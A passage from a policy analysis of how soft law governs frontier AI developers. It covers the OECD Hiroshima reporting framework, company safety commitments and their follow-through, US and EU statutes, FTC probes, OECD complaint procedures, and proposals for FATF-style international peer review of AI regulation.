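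Even the more detailed answers were mostly general and difficult to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some developers of large models relied on their own published policies and were vague about how these worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues find it paradoxical that the companies with the most capacity to answer, and under the most scrutiny, may disclose less detail. They partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not what it did.

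Version 2.0 has made it easier to count what organisations report. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, opened a series on the 31 reports submitted between June and September, and the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* followed on 1 December. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explain how their risk management covers agents over a system's life. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. This gap is worrying because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has access to a company's files or payments.

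Figures like these were hard to extract from the free text of the first round. They still depend on what organisations choose to disclose, so some of the other 18 may assess whole systems without mentioning it. The counts also give a frontier developer the same weight as a small consultancy, so a reader interested in the most capable models has to read a handful of individual reports.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out a more basic omission: version 2.0 of the questionnaire has no questions about which AI risks a company is exposed to, or which safeguard is meant to reduce which risk. A company could therefore describe a thorough risk management process without naming any of the risks it manages. They do credit version 2.0 with structured questions, separate questions for different roles and attention to systemic risks. It also has a question where organisations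 can describe contexts in which their systems could pose intolerable risks.

Their main study suggests that this matters because companies left to choose which risks to discuss tend to write about some and omit others. The researchers examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including any Hiroshima reports they found, for acknowledgements of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported safeguards, but companies rarely connected a safeguard to a specific risk. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk that it doesn't mention in public. The criticism of the questionnaire is based on its wording,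 so neither limitation weakens it.

### Why companies report and why they oppose ranking

Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations in April and May 2025. Seven were Japanese companies and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, usually with the people who had drafted the answers. The researchers also approached the other eight, including Anthropic, but could not arrange interviews, in some cases because they got no reply.

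The interviewees wrote their reports for different readers. Some wanted recognition from international bodies or influence over future regulation. Others hoped to reassure business customers, who could use a report when choosing a supplier, or to improve their reputation with the public. Many also said the process helped internally, because departments that seldom worked together had to agree on who was responsible for what in order to answer the questions. Participants told the OECD much the same, and added that the exercise helped them compare themselves with other companies.

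Reporting may also save work elsewhere. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce presents a common framework as an answer to conflicting national rules. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by two authors connected with the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compares version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU's rules. It finds that 80% of the questions refer to requirements the EU rules also cover, so a company can reuse evidence it has prepared for European regulators. For a company already bound by those rules, much of what the questionnaire adds is therefore publicity.

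These accounts come from companies that chose to take part, and one comes from a company promoting its own participation. They are credible about the benefits they describe, which are mostly coordination, learning and reputation. A company could gain all of these without delaying a release or running an additional test.

Ranking the reports might put stronger pressure on companies. On 3 June 2025 Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo with most of their interviewees, government officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly, and the OECD records the same opposition among reporting organisations. Opponents fear that ranking would penalise companies for honesty and discourage them from taking part. Ema and colleagues agree that simple scores could do harm, because companies would try to raise their scores instead of being transparent.

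The objection is serious because, as long as nobody checks the answers, a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it, and a company that dislikes its score can leave. But Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with better practices gain little if outsiders can't tell them apart from the rest, and that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps.

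Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone verifies the companies' answers. If independent auditors checked them, hiding a weakness would be riskier and a ranking would be less likely to reward it. Ema and colleagues would leave audits to schemes outside the framework. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of their reports an auditor has examined, when, and what the auditor found. They also suggest that governments consider good reports when buying or funding AI. That would give companies a reason to stay in the framework even if they disliked being compared.

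### The missing steps

The Reporting Framework fully includes only one of the six steps of a peer review, publication. The company does its own desk study and writes its own report, and nobody visits it. The OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but does not assess the substance. In the notice above the public list, the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. A place under the HAIP Brand does not certify that a company complies with the Code.

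Most importantly, a company does not have to defend its report to its peers, whereas a government under OECD peer review has to answer questions from other countries' officials in Paris. Frontier developers can read one another's reports, and some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had done so. The OECD's analyses discuss the reports as a group and do not make recommendations to each company. Annual updates therefore show what a company has chosen to change, but readers have no list of outside criticisms to compare those changes with.

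The rules could support stronger oversight. The OECD may ask a company for non-public supporting information or for an additional submission between annual reports. It may also delist an organisation that has acted inconsistently with its report or knowingly given false information. But since the Secretariat does not verify answers, evidence of either would probably have to come from a journalist, a regulator or an employee. Delisting would also be a mild penalty, given that Meta and xAI have never filed a report.

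The lack of checking matters to the companies too. A frontier developer that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it may not want to act alone, just as a government may not want to prosecute its own exporters for bribery if other governments don't prosecute theirs. The developer needs to know whether its rivals really run the tests they describe, and it cannot learn this from an unchecked report.

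## Whether soft law can bind frontier developers: the record from 2023 to 2026

A frontier developer that files a Hiroshima report takes on no legal duty, but the report might still constrain it. To "bind" a company can mean creating a legal duty whose breach a court or regulator can punish. It can also mean making the consequences of non-compliance serious enough that the company changes its conduct, whatever the law requires. Whether soft law can do this is an empirical question. A legal duty does not guarantee it either. Many states in the Working Group on Bribery have never concluded a foreign bribery case, even though they are under a treaty obligation.

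### The arguments for and against

Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that governments can agree on soft law more quickly, give up less sovereignty to it, and adjust it more easily while they are still unsure about the problem. This suits AI well, since the OECD could replace a definition that fit chatbots poorly without asking any parliament to ratify the change. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that soft law lets companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and use one approach across countries with different legal systems.

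Wang and colleagues also set out the case against voluntary commitments. A company can stay out, or join and do only part of the work, without penalty. Even a well-meaning company may fail to carry out a measure if its suppliers or rivals must act too. Meanwhile, the public promise creates an impression of action. OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) goes further, concluding that voluntary standards alone do not make companies behave responsibly, so governments must regulate. OECD Watch is a civil-society network that helps people complain about companies, and it mostly sees cases where something went wrong.

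Some of these objections have answers. Companies that stay out of one scheme may join another. Meta and xAI, for example, have never filed a Hiroshima report, but both signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. Companies can also agree to outside checks without a law. Competitive pressure is harder to address because a rival gains when a developer delays, even if everyone's reports are accurate. A statute can remove that advantage within one market by covering every competitor there, though developers in other countries may still benefit.

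### What companies did with their promises

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House on product safety, security and public trust, and nine more had joined by July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

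The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did best on watermarking and tracing the origin of content, averaging 92%, partly because those that make no images or audio got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The worst area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The average there is either 17% or 23%, because the study gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, averaging 34%.

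All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a channel for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

These scores measure published evidence, so they may not reflect what companies actually did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. A high score also does not show that the commitments changed a company's behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. They also found that some companies assessed themselves generously. Meta, for example, counted publishing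 facts about its models as fulfilling its promise to share information with governments and other companies.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of the large developers published a framework. A table by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, lists six of the eight developers it covers as signatories, all with published frameworks. Anthropic and xAI told the Institute that they had substantially implemented theirs. OpenAI and Z.ai were still implementing theirs, and the Institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got.

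Self-assessment looks unreliable here too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. It also finds that Z.ai has no published framework, though the Institute's own table contradicts this. The index urges Mistral AI, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full framework.

For the Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. The grades partly reflect the views of the Institute and its panel. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, which is closer to a policy position than a safety practice.

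The Index's most important finding, which depends less on grading, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a red line. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Companies kept many of their less demanding promises but loosened this one, which could have put them behind competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms.

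### Statutes that adopt the commitments

Legislators can attach penalties to a voluntary commitment by writing its content into law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way of meeting these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply regardless. Meta declined to sign and is still subject to the Act, whereas it can ignore the voluntary Hiroshima Process.

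A comparison published by the OECD links 80% of the Hiroshima questions to EU requirements, but only 58% of those linked questions align with the requirements strongly or partly, which is less than half of the whole questionnaire. The purposes also differ, since the EU requires a company to manage certain risks and answer to a regulator.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out the framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also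 takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

These laws legally require much of what companies promised in Seoul, even from companies that made no promises there. They may already have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers, including xAI and Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some of these still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.

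But SB 53 does not set the level of risk at which a developer must stop. A company can raise its own threshold if it publishes the change and its reasons. California can therefore hold a developer to its current promise but cannot stop it from replacing that promise with a weaker one, which is roughly what happened to the pledges to pause.

### False statements and outside auditors

American consumer-protection law can also give legal force to a voluntary statement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including deceptive claims that a company had no obligation to make. It regards a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer falsely told customers that outside experts test every model before release, the FTC could bring a case even without a law on AI.

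In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The subpoenas do not mean that either company deceived anyone.

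Whatever the outcome, this kind of enforcement could discourage the openness that soft law depends on. A company is safest if it publishes little, or makes only general statements that nobody could prove false. Bogen and colleagues found many such statements in the Hiroshima reports.

Auditors can examine what a company does as well as what it says. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI in general) on 29 September 2026. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are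 due in January, so the auditors are due to be in place before the standards.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which fairly describes the legal position. The audits will be most useful if auditors can examine unreleased models and publish unfavorable findings. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace it, a conflict of interest that has long existed in accounting, even under far more detailed rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force.

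### Complaints to national contact points

The complaints procedure under the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises can reach a company directly. The Guidelines, first adopted in 1976, are recommendations from governments to business. In each of the 52 countries that adhere to them, a government-backed office called a National Contact Point hears complaints from any interested person or organisation about companies operating in or from that country. If a complaint involves more than one country, the offices agree on which of them will lead. The lead office decides whether the issues deserve further examination and, if so, offers mediation. It then publishes a final statement, usually with recommendations and sometimes with a finding that the company did not observe the Guidelines. It is supposed to check afterwards what the company did.

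The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports that these offices received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record, and closed 56, of which they had accepted 30. Seven cases ended in an agreement and seven in a finding against the company. The average case took 29 months, although the indicative limit is 12 to 14. The offices reported following up on recommendations in only six cases. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations, two had carried out none, and the offices reached no conclusion in the other two cases. SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* describes an earlier OECD Watch study of 250 complaints, in which the vast majority of accepted cases brought neither a remedy nor a change in the company's behaviour.

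A Dutch case against Uber gives some idea of what a complaint about AI might achieve. In April 2021 an alliance of drivers' organisations complained about pay, safety and the way Uber blocked drivers from its app. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the contact point found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three respects. One was that its blocking of drivers was not transparent enough and lacked an effective way to appeal, which was more serious given the risks of algorithmic decisions and alleged racial bias. The contact point made recommendations, which was all it had the power to do. The process took four years, long enough for developers to release several generations of AI models.

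The procedure covers companies that the Hiroshima Reporting Framework excludes. The French contact point applied it to the clothing retailer Shein, whose headquarters are outside the adhering countries, because Shein sells in France. The contact point found against Shein, which disputed the analysis. A complaint about DeepSeek's services in France could arguably proceed on the same basis.

Early in 2026 the OECD (2026) published due diligence guidance for AI, which contact points can use when deciding complaints. It asks companies to build responsible conduct into their policies, look for harm they might cause or be connected with, prevent or reduce it, track the results, report publicly, and help repair any damage. It addresses suppliers of data, computing and finance as well as companies that develop or use AI. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD keeps it separate from legal liability.

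OECD Watch considers the guidance useful but complains that it does not set out the range of harms AI can do. The OECD deliberately left the list open so that the text would not become outdated, but someone who accuses a developer of neglecting a particular danger therefore has to argue from general steps. The guidance also suggests that business customers put pressure on a supplier and, as a last resort, leave it. But the OECD acknowledges that so few companies develop general-purpose AI that leaving one may be "difficult or impossible".

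Contact points are better suited to addressing visible harm, such as bias in a hiring system, than the dangers of an unreleased model. Outsiders seldom know enough about such a model to complain about it, and a finding two years later would come too late to stop its release.

### Reviewing the governments that regulate developers

Governments peer review each other's contact points, examining how well each office handles complaints about companies. AI lacks a similar arrangement. The reviews were once voluntary but are now compulsory. Accountability Counsel, ICAR and OECD Watch's *Advancing and Strengthening the OECD National Contact Point Peer Review Process* (2018) drew on interviews with 27 people and found that reviewers often told an office only that it "may wish to consider" a change. Reviewers asked Belgium to consider including campaign groups in its contact point. Belgium considered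 this but chose to hold an annual meeting with them instead. Offices tended to carry out easy recommendations, such as better publicity, and the researchers thought refusing the others was unlikely to have consequences.

Reviews of money-laundering controls do have consequences. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 and whose secretariat is at the OECD, examines whether a state has adopted the recommended laws and whether those laws work in practice. It publishes a "grey list" of states with serious weaknesses and a blacklist of the worst cases. Banks then treat business with those states as riskier. The IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows to emerging and developing economies by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

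*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions that had adopted minimum standards and enforced them on their own developers. Participating states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could deny those jurisdictions inputs such as advanced chips. A developer that wanted to sell abroad would have a reason to want strict enforcement at home. The plan leaves out military AI, which states are unlikely to open to inspection.

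This would address competitive pressure more directly than any commitment companies have signed so far, because a government could regulate its developers with some assurance that other governments were doing the same. But the United States and China would both have to take part, since most frontier developers are based in those two countries.

The United States and China would both gain from knowing what the other's developers were doing, and both already accept FATF reviews. But the United States would have to let foreign officials, including Chinese ones, judge a federal system that relies heavily on a voluntary accord. The American government can act quickly. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. However, examiners would have trouble assessing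 such an order because it applied to one product and didn't set a standard for every developer.

China would have more rules to show. The Institute attributes the ratings of several Chinese developers largely to regulation at home rather than to the companies' own initiative. To show that officials enforce those rules, China would have to admit foreign examiners, and it might expect access to advanced chips in return. The United States restricts chip exports for military and strategic reasons, which a certificate for civilian safety would not remove.

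The threat of exclusion would also work least well on these two countries. It can work on a small exporter that depends on the American market, but few governments could do without American AI. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies but did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a disclosure law at the start of 2021, partly to meet international standards, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. In 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law.

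Other countries could begin without the United States and China and hope that they join later. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, the scheme would at first cover only Mistral AI in France and perhaps Google DeepMind's London operations.
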